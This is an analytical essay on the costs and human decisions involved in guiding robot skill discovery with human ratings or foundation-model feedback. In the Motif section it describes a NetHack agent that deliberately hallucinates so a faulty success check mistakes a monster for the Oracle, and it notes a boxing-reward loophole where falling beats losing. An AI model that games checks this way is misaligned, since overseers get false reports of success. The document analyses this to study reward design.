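A person who rates during training also has to wait between sessions. HaSD's settings for its simulated robots are ten sessions of 280 comparisons, one every 50,000 steps. The simpler robots trained for five million steps in 24 hours, so at a steady speed the sessions would be about 14 minutes of training apart. Rating 280 pairs of pictures takes 12 minutes. If training paused for each session, the rater would spend two hours rating and slightly more than two hours waiting, in gaps too short for much other work. In the actual experiments, a program gave the answers instead of a person.

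### What a model adds to a training run

Yang and colleagues report that FoG runs about 1.5 times slower than METRA and that no run took more than 24 hours on their A100 and H100 GPUs. At that ratio, a 24-hour run would have taken about 16 hours without the foundation model, so the model adds at most about eight hours.

CLIP, which scores every second image, presumably takes most of that time. If it takes all eight hours, scoring every tenth image instead would cut them to about 1.6, though the cheetah would flip more often. A rule written by a chatbot should add almost no time.

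*Embodied Learning of Reward for Musculoskeletal Control with Vision Language Models* (2025) reports a similar overhead for a method that trains simulated bodies with muscles. In each stage, training takes five to six minutes, making a video takes about a minute, and the vision language model takes about another minute to respond. A human rater would also need the video, so only the last minute is specific to the model.

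### What a paid model charges

CLIP is free to download, but providers of larger models usually charge for each call. Spending reported in papers is a better guide to the cost than a price list, because it reflects the pictures and text in real queries.

*PhySA* (2026) uses a vision-language model to help train a simulated humanoid to walk. The other figures for models come from outside robotics. Models judge answers to medical questions in *Breaking Failure Cascades* (2026), scan and rewrite recorded demonstrations in *Context-Grounded Skill Internalization for Vision-Language Agents* (2026), and judge long attempts at office-style computer work in *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026). The best comparison for a human price is the screenshot sorting that Baker and colleagues paid for in 2022.

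| What the price covers | Judge | Reported spending | Price for each item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical answer | Model | At most $215 for about 107,000 calls | At most 0.2 cents |
| Humanoid's walking | Model | $0.0848 for four calls | 2.1 cents |
| Minecraft screenshot | Crowd worker | $320 for 8,800 labels | 3.6 cents, half of it in fees |
| Recorded demonstration | Model | $1,378 for 2,281 recordings | 60 cents |
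| Attempt at computer work | Model | About $120 for 184 attempts | 65 cents |

*Latent Failure, Distant Repair* also reports that human annotation cost $100 for each of ten annotators per group of failures. That price covers a batch of labels rather than a single one.

The model prices differ by a factor of about 300. Much of the difference probably comes from how much material the model processes, since the two highest prices are for long recordings. The choice of model also matters. The medical figure is an upper limit because it divides the whole reported training cost by the number of calls in one pass through the data.

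FoG uses a small model on the laboratory's own machines because paying for each call would be expensive. It scores every second image, which means 500,000 scores per million steps, and these would cost about $10,600 at *PhySA*'s price per call. *PhySA* makes only four calls per million steps, and in a single test run they caused no measurable slowdown. It estimates that a billion steps would cost $85 for the calls and $16 for the electricity.

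Code costs less over a long run because the model writes it before training starts. *PhySA* estimates that a single request for reward code, as in the Text2Reward method, costs under 50 cents, and FoG's rule for the cheetah should cost about the same. *PhySA* puts one Eureka search at $25 to $30, but Ma and colleagues ran five searches for each task, which would cost $125 to $150, plus the cost of training as many as 400 candidate agents.

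### When a person is the cheaper rater

RL-VLM-F's only guidance cost is for the labels that train its reward model, but it needs many of them. Wang and colleagues allowed up to 20,000 comparisons for opening a drawer, each requiring two calls to a vision-language model. At 2.1 cents a call, that comes to about $850. A person who made one comparison every 2.6 seconds would need 14 hours, which would cost $286 at the $20 an hour that Baker and colleagues paid their Minecraft players.

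At those prices, a person is cheaper than two model calls if a comparison takes less than 7.6 seconds. A person can easily compare two still pictures in that time, but not two five-second clips shown in turn. At 0.2 cents a call, though, the model's 20,000 labels would cost only $80, and a person would have to make each comparison in 0.7 seconds to match that price. Which option is cheaper therefore depends on whether a very cheap model is accurate enough for the task.

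Making fewer calls can lower quality. When Wang and colleagues combined the two prompts into one, halving the number of calls, the success rate fell on three of the four tasks they tested.

Rankings may be a better way to save money. In *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs (2026) had a model rank three, four or five images in one call. A ranking of five images gives ten pairwise comparisons, which would take RL-VLM-F 20 calls. In each of three robot-arm tasks, at least one ranking size did about as well as the pairwise methods or better. The cost falls by less than the number of calls does, because a call with five images costs more than a call with two, and the best ranking size has to be found for each task.

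### The same account for each source

This table compares the costs. The costs of human ratings are based on $20 an hour and range from that of 40 grades with five-second clips to that of 1,400 comparisons with ten-second clips. The costs of a paid model are based on *PhySA*'s price and cover RL-VLM-F's range of 500 to 20,000 comparisons.

| Cost | Demonstrations | Human ratings | CLIP scores | Labels from a paid model |
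|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human time | Seconds to label eight clips, but possibly days to obtain them | 5 minutes to 9 hours | Time to write and test two sentences | Time to write and test a goal |
| Money | Almost nothing if clips exist, thousands of dollars if they need a large collection | $2 to $180 | No charge per score | $21 to $850 |
| Extra computing | A small classifier, and sometimes an expert agent to film | A small reward model, or none in COLLIE | Up to 8 hours per run | Training a reward model |
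| Set-up and checking | Backgrounds that don't give the answer away | Instructions and a rating screen | Visible cues, a suitable α and a check of the scores | Camera angle, prompt and a check of the labels |
| Another run with the same intention | Reuse the classifier | Rate again, or reuse the reward model | Pay for the computing again | Query again, or reuse the reward model |
| A new intention | Find or record new clips | Collect new labels | Write new sentences | Write a new goal and buy new labels |

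Reusing human ratings saves money, but raters then can't respond to new behaviour, as in HaSD's human trial. Demonstrations are the cheapest source for repeated runs if the clips already exist.

### A worked comparison

The next table compares the cost of rating with the cost of FoG's eight extra hours, assuming that a rater earns $20 an hour and a graphics processor rents for $2 an hour. The rental price is only an assumption, and prices vary. Each set of ratings contains 1,400 comparisons, except in the last row.

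| Situation | Human rating | Model's extra computing |
|---|---|---|
| One intention, one run, still pictures | $20 | $16 |
| The same, with five-second clips | $98 | $16 |
| Five-second clips and a specialist at $100 an hour | $489 | $16 |
| Five runs, still pictures, new ratings each time | $100 | $80 |
| Five runs, still pictures, ratings reused | $20 | $80 |
| Ten intentions, one run each, still pictures | $200 | $160 |
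| One run, 40 grades, five-second clips | $2 | $16 |

The two costs in the first row are so close that a small change in either hourly price would reverse their order. Longer clips and specialist raters each make the model cheaper relative to human feedback, and their effects multiply. If every intention needs its own ratings and its own run, adding intentions raises both costs in the same proportion, so the comparison does not change.

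The cost comparison changes if one run can serve several intentions. SRSD learned four kinds of behaviour from one set of 400 labels, while FoG failed when given two intentions at once. A FoG user might therefore need a separate run for each intention, and each could cost $48 if it lasts a full 24 hours. SRSD's labels would cost about $17 in total with five-second clips. This assumes that 400 labels are enough for robots as well as for paths in a room, which SRSD's human trial did not test.

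The $16 for extra computing would buy 48 minutes of rating, enough for about 1,120 comparisons of still pictures or about 230 of five-second clips. A rating method that needs a few dozen labels is therefore cheaper than FoG's extra computing, even with video. So far, the evidence that a few dozen labels are enough comes from simple intentions, such as staying inside a circle.

A laboratory that owns idle graphics processors would pay for little more than electricity, so the model would be cheaper in nearly every row. Eight hours of computing can also run overnight, while a person who rates during training has to be available at set times. But HaSD's runs with its more complicated robots took 72 hours, so an hour of rating would add little to the total time.

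### The costs that papers leave out

The comparison leaves out the time people spend making a foundation model useful. An hour of writing and testing sentences for the model costs $20 at the rater's wage, which is more than FoG's extra computing costs, and a researcher doing this work probably earns more than a rater. Human raters also need instructions, but they can ask about anything unclear.

Some of the preparation is specific to the task. Wang and colleagues could easily hide the robot arm because it was simulated. For a real robot, they suggest inpainting, which uses software to fill in the part of the picture that the arm covers. This would add a processing step for every image given to the model.

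Mistakes that appear only after training cost far more. The Quadruped barely moved with α = 0, so Yang and colleagues had to train it again with α = 0.1. Another run takes 24 hours, three times the eight hours that CLIP adds. Repeating the new setting with three seeds, as in their main experiments, could take up to 72 hours, or $144 at the assumed price.

Wrong labels can waste a whole run in the same way. The robot arm learned nothing useful from PrefVLM's model labels alone, so their low price saved nothing. Combining them with human labels spared Ghosh and colleagues from collecting another 1,000 human labels. Those would take a rater 43 minutes with still pictures, at a cost of about $14, or 3.5 hours with five-second clips. For a task whose pictures are easy to judge, collecting the extra labels might cost less than setting up and debugging the model.

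Overconfident models make wrong labels harder to find. *DAPPER* (2025), which studies how to choose robot behaviours that are easy to compare, reports that vision-language models are often overconfident when choosing between behaviours. If a model outputs "can't tell" for two clips, the researcher loses only the price of the query, but if it picks one anyway, the reward model may learn from an unnoticed mistake.

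If each run has the same independent chance q of failing and someone repeats it until it works, they will need an average of 1/(1 − q) runs. With a one-in-four chance of failure, that is 1.33 runs, so failures add an average of eight hours to a 24-hour run, as much as CLIP's whole overhead. Human ratings and demonstrations can cause failed runs too, but no paper discussed here reports a failure rate that would allow a fair comparison.

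Checking a scorer before training is cheap by comparison. A person could label 100 recorded images or short clips and compare the answers with the model's. With five seconds to view each one and 2.7 seconds to answer, this would take 13 minutes and cost about $4. The check would not catch errors on behaviour the agent has yet to discover, so someone would still have to watch the finished skills. Watching 100 of them for ten seconds each would take another 17 minutes, whichever source had guided the training.

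## What people still decide when a foundation model gives the feedback

People decide what the agent will learn when they write two sentences, repeat a failed run and watch the finished skills, even though these tasks take up little of a project's budget. Only the scoring fits the claim by Yang and colleagues that FoG "eliminates the need for human involvement", because their own experiments still depended on many human decisions.

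### What the team behind FoG decided

| Decision | What Yang and colleagues chose |
|---|---|
| What to discourage or encourage | Flipping, forbidden areas, a twisted posture, a running posture |
| Wording for the model | A wanted and an unwanted sentence for each intention |
| How to make the intention visible | Floor colours in place of left and right |
| How strict to be | α = 0, or 0.1 to stop the Quadruped flipping without stopping it moving |
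| How often to score | Every second image |
| Size of the skill vector | Two numbers for the humanoid, four for the cheetah |
| What the robot has to cope with | In one task, a string that holds the humanoid upright |
| Whether the result is good enough | Counts of flips, maps of where the skills go, ten human judges |

People made all of these decisions, and CLIP did the labelling. If a method needs a score for every other image, a person who spent 2.7 seconds on each, as the raters in the SRSD trial did, would need 375 hours to label a million steps of training. But methods that ask people need far fewer answers. COLLIE used only 40 grades, or about five minutes of rating, so FoG may save very little human time when the intention is simple.

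A person had to pick the floor colours that stand in for left and right, so the guidance depends on those colours. If someone repainted the floor, the same sentences could send the robot into the area it was supposed to avoid.

A person also needed to check the coded rules carefully. For the Ant, the team told the chatbot that the robot always starts at [0, 0] and asked for a function that checks whether it is in the north. The function reads the second number in the state, below a comment that begins with "Assuming", but the paper's main text describes the north–south coordinate as the first number. The team may have been counting from zero in the text, as Python does, but a rule that read the wrong number could have taught the Ant to go east. Someone has to check how the simulator orders its state to find out which number is right.

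With the humanoid, people changed the task itself. The string hangs from an anchor that moves along with the robot, so the robot can't fall and only its posture while travelling is left to determine. METRA's humanoid wriggled along in a squat, while FoG's moved in more natural postures. The guidance had a real effect, but people had already removed the need to stay upright, which is the hardest part of learning to run.

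A model could probably take over some of this work. A language model could write the pair of sentences from a one-line request, and a program could try several values of α. But the program would need a measure of success. For the Quadruped, that means deciding how much flipping to accept for a given gain in exploration, which depends on what people want. Yang and colleagues also concede that nothing guarantees an appropriate score function, so someone has to look at the results whether a person or a model wrote the sentences.

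### What a model adds unasked

FoG describes the wanted behaviour for the cheetah with the sentence that the robot "stands normally". It doesn't define "normally", so the meaning comes from CLIP's training on images and captions. This is convenient for a user who has the ordinary meaning in mind. Someone who wanted a robot to crawl under furniture would have to say so, because "normally" would probably favour standing.

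Motif shows more clearly how much a model can add to what people specify. Klissarov and colleagues compared NetHack agents trained on the game's score, on a reward learned from Llama 2's preferences, and on both. The agent trained on the score alone rushed down the dungeon, since new levels and the gold in them earn points. The agent trained on Motif's reward alone killed more monsters, gained more experience levels and lived longer, which is closer to how people play. Agents trained with Motif were also less likely to kill their pet.

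The hints in Motif's standard prompt didn't mention survival or pets, so the agent's behavior on both seems to come from Llama 2's general knowledge of good play. The evidence is stronger for the pet than for survival, because an agent that lives longer sees more messages and can collect more reward from them. It might therefore learn to stay alive even if Llama 2's feedback didn't favor survival.

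A more specific prompt still leaves some things unspecified. Klissarov and colleagues also looked at which game messages earned the most reward under the prompts that steered the agent towards gold, descent or combat.

| Added instruction | Some of the messages with the highest reward |
|---|---|
| Prefer agents that maximise their gold | "In what direction?", "$ - 2 gold pieces." |
| Prefer agents that go down the dungeon | "In what direction?", "The door resists!", "You can see again." |
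| Prefer agents that engage in combat | "You hit the newt.", "You miss the newt." |

None of the messages listed for the instruction to go down the dungeon mentions stairs. Klissarov and colleagues interpret them as encouraging the agent to explore each level better, which is a sensible way to find the stairs but differs from the instruction. The messages for the combat instruction match it more literally, since an agent that misses a newt is still engaging in combat. Both readings of the instructions are defensible, but a user who wanted the agent to descend quickly or hit accurately would discover the difference only by inspecting the rewards or watching the agent.

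The assumptions that fill in the unstated part of an intention also depend on the model. If a laboratory replaces the model but keeps the prompt, the assumptions behind the scores may change.

### The agent that hallucinated its goal

NetHack's Oracle lives more than five levels down, and an agent earns 50 points for finding it and nothing along the way. The agent that succeeded about 30% of the time, where nobody had made meaningful progress without human demonstrations, was learning from a weighted sum of this task reward and Motif's reward. Yet it almost never went past the first level. It had learned to do this:

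1. It stays alive for thousands of turns until it meets a yellow mold, a monster whose body contains a hallucinogen.
2. It kills the mold and immediately eats the corpse.
3. The character starts to hallucinate, and the game now displays monsters under false appearances, for example as a yeti.
4. The agent stops fighting. It looks for a monster and leaves it alone, even if the monster attacks.
5. If the agent survives and the hallucination lasts long enough, the monster eventually takes on the appearance of the Oracle.
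6. The program that checks for success detects what looks like the Oracle nearby and awards the 50 points.

Nobody meant to reward this behaviour. The task's designers wanted the agent to travel into the dungeon, and Llama 2's preferences favoured fighting and exploring. Klissarov and colleagues use the term *misalignment by composition* for cases where two rewards that each lead to acceptable behaviour alone lead to unwanted behaviour when combined.

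The check for success was already faulty before Motif, although the name implies that the fault lies in combining the rewards. The check tested only whether something looked like the Oracle. An agent trained on the task reward alone didn't exploit this, probably because it played too poorly to survive, kill the mold and endure an attack. Motif's reward made the agent competent enough to exploit a flaw that people had left in the check, and a stronger agent trained only on the task reward might have done the same. If this explanation is right, a good guidance signal can expose mistakes in another reward that did no harm while the agent was weak.

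FoG's two rewards could also combine badly, because METRA drives the agent to unfamiliar states and CLIP may misjudge some of them. Yang and colleagues report no exploit like the Oracle one, although the Quadruped that hardly moved had a much simpler way to do well on one part of the objective at the expense of the other.

People found the hallucination trick by examining what the agent did. The success rate alone would have looked like a breakthrough. Klissarov and colleagues then tested a corrected task, in which finding the Oracle counts only if the agent is not hallucinating. Motif succeeded less often on this task but still did well. With the reworded prompt, the agent went down the dungeon and looked for the real Oracle. Nobody reading the two prompts could have predicted which would lead to the trick, so people still need to watch what the agent does, even when they word the prompt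 carefully.

No later paper discussed here follows an exploit from start to finish in this way. The closest case is the agent that froze in static postures when it had only CLIP's scores. The 2026 reward models that accepted an egg in place of an onion made the kind of mistake an agent could exploit, but no agent was being trained with them. Agents probably do exploit such mistakes sometimes, because reinforcement learning favours whatever scores well, but how often this happens with current models is unknown.

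### Whether guidance can react to surprises

Hussonnois and colleagues object to prompts and safety constraints, as they do to demonstrations, because people fix them in advance. They call their approach *reactive guidance* because a person judges what the agent is actually doing.

People can rewrite a prompt at any time, and a model can score every image, whereas a person sees only a small sample. If the prompt changed, CLIP could rescore stored images so that the agent could still learn from its earlier experience. RL-VLM-F already queries its model throughout training.

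A model that looks at every image still compares each one with the same sentences. If the cheetah learns to run with its head dragging along the ground, CLIP may well score every image as closer to "stands normally" than to "flips over". A person who sees one video of this can reject it, even though nobody had thought to forbid it. The person's intention covers more than the written sentences do, and being present during training gives them a chance to apply it.

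A capable foundation model might also do some of this by filling gaps, as Llama 2 apparently did with the pet. The assumptions it makes without being asked would then be an advantage. CLIP in FoG has little opportunity to fill gaps because it only outputs which of two sentences fits better.

SRSD is less reactive in practice than its description suggests. It keeps the number of wanted categories fixed throughout training. The interface for human raters has a button for adding a category, but only up to a maximum chosen in advance, and Hussonnois and colleagues leave categories that change over time to future work. The feedback schedule is a bigger limitation. For the simulated robots, SRSD collects 140 labels per session, with a session every 20,000 steps starting at step 20,000. A budget of 1,400 labels therefore runs out at about step 200,000 of a two-million-step run, assuming both figures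 count the same steps. For the remaining 90% of training, a network trained on the old labels supplies the guidance, and raters can no longer respond to what the agent does.

HaSD's ten feedback sessions with its simpler robots also fall within about the first tenth of a run. Spreading the same labels over the whole run would be easy, but the agent would then practise longer with little guidance at the start.

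Neither side has tested its claim directly. The SRSD experiments use environments that don't change and categories that the experimenters know beforehand, and a program gives most of the answers. SRSD's human trial took place during training, but the raters had planned the test themselves. FoG's sentences stayed the same within each run. However, the Quadruped's α changed after people saw the result, and Ma and colleagues' humanoid improved when someone described its faults between rounds of training. Those cases show that people can react by revising instructions to a model, but this requires another run. A useful test would introduce a new hazard halfway through training, without telling the raters or the person in charge of the prompt, and measure how long each approach takes to respond.

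### Constraints and game rules

Besides demonstrations, ratings and prompts, people can express an intention through constraints. In safety-aware skill discovery, a 2023 method by Sunin Kim and colleagues, the user defines these before training. Yang and colleagues point out that the method works only when the agent receives its state as numbers. A written constraint has the advantage that anyone can read and dispute it, and if the agent obeys it and still does damage, it is clear whose rule was incomplete. But Hussonnois and colleagues' objection about surprises applies fully, because a constraint covers only what its author thought of.

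Game rules leave more of the robots' behavior open. In Rho and colleagues' 2026 self-play method, the designer states what counts as winning, and the robots work out how to win. Although nobody asked the boxing humanoid to guard itself, it learned a skill that raises its arms in front of its upper body, much like a guard against punches. The method may seem to spare the designer from deciding what good movement is, especially since Rho and colleagues say that a few lines of code are enough to specify a game.

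Their boxing reward nevertheless has eleven terms, which they adapted from earlier work on simulated boxing. Among other things, it encourages the robot to face its opponent and discourages sideways movement, sudden changes of action and collisions between its own limbs. People also chose a weight for each term, and in effect decided that one very hard punch is worth nearly as much as a victory. A blow to the head at 10 metres per second removes 22,500 of the opponent's 100,000 points and earns a reward of 125 × 0.225, or about 28, while winning the match earns 30.

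The weights also contain a possible loophole. Losing a match carries a penalty of 30, but falling over voids the round with a penalty of only 3, so a boxer about to lose would score better by falling on purpose. Rho and colleagues don't report this behaviour, and their final boxer won more than 80% of its matches against every earlier version, so those opponents can't have done it often. The Oracle check has the same kind of gap, and a person wrote the rule in both cases.

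People also had to define variety when they evaluated the skills, because they wrote a separate prompt for describing each robot's videos. For the robot arm, they asked the model which part of the table the arm moved over, so two skills counted as different if they covered different regions. For the Ant, they told the model to answer "no semantic meaning" if it could not name a useful task for the behaviour, which left the definition of "useful" to the model.

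In this method, the designer is responsible for which skills the robot learns, and Rho and colleagues acknowledge that a robot trained to box is unlikely to learn delicate work with its hands. The person at the keyboard is then responsible for how the robot uses its skills. Five people, two of them authors, tried controlling the robot after reading brief tips and practising for at most five minutes. They succeeded in at least 84% of attempts on each of three new tasks, such as steering the humanoid through a maze.

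### When a model also proposes the tasks

In *LiFT* (2023), a language model guides the agent towards tasks to learn, and a vision-language model rewards it for completing them. The paper describes this as learning without human supervision and reports better results than earlier unsupervised methods. The agent practises in MineDojo, a research platform built on Minecraft. People still chose the platform and the models, but they don't have to choose each task.

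That goes further than FoG, where a person at least writes down what to avoid. The paper's expectation is that the models will lead the agent to meaningful behaviour because they have absorbed common sense from the web. This may be reasonable in Minecraft, where many players have written about what is worth doing, but it is weaker for an unusual robot or workplace. If a proposed task were harmful, no particular person would have chosen it. Responsibility would fall on whoever started the system and decided how much to check.

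*InSight* (Wang, Osterberg and colleagues, 2026) gives the foundation model a narrower role. It starts with a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and an instruction into robot movements. Given a new task, such as pouring from a bottle, a separate vision-language model breaks it into steps and identifies those the robot has not learned. For each missing step, it proposes a direction and a distance or angle, and a simple controller carries out the movement. A vision-language model then compares images from before and after to decide whether the task succeeded. Successful examples of the new step go into the robot's training data.

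In simulation, a robot that had seen 150 demonstrations of picking up and placing a block learned to flip the block over. It collected 246 successful flips in 479 attempts and then succeeded 75% of the time, compared with 80% for a model trained on human demonstrations of flipping. A real robot arm learned to twist open a bottle cap and to pour, with success rates of 92% and 96% over 25 trials each. A baseline that used the same vision-language model to control the arm directly had success rates of 32% and 16%.

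A model can almost completely replace demonstrations of a new step, at least when the step is a movement along or around one axis. People still had a substantial role. They named the task, supplied the original demonstrations, gave the model examples of how finely to divide a task, and judged the final trials on the real robot. They also reset the scene by hand between attempts. Collecting 20 good examples of pouring took 31 attempts and 85 minutes, and a person had to be available throughout.

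InSight may be less vulnerable to exploits than an agent that maximises a score. If its judge wrongly accepts an attempt, a bad example enters the training data, but the robot isn't rewarded for finding more such mistakes. How people judged the final trials suggests that few bad examples entered the data or that they did little harm. However, a model both proposes the movements and judges them, so the same misunderstanding of the task could affect both steps and go unnoticed until a person checks.

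Wang, Osterberg and colleagues mention other 2026 systems, including ENPIRE, ASPIRE and RATs, that go further in letting agents direct their own learning or improve their own programs. Results from software agents give some reason for caution. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, survey language-model agents whose skills are stored procedures, such as scripts or written instructions. They cite a benchmark in which curated skills raised success rates by an average of 16.2 percentage points, while skills the agents generated themselves lowered them by 1.3. They attribute the drop to agents storing rules that were wrong or too specific. Written procedures are very different from robot movements, and InSight tries each movement on the robot before keeping it, which may filter out many of the bad ones. It can do this because a person has already said what the movement should achieve.
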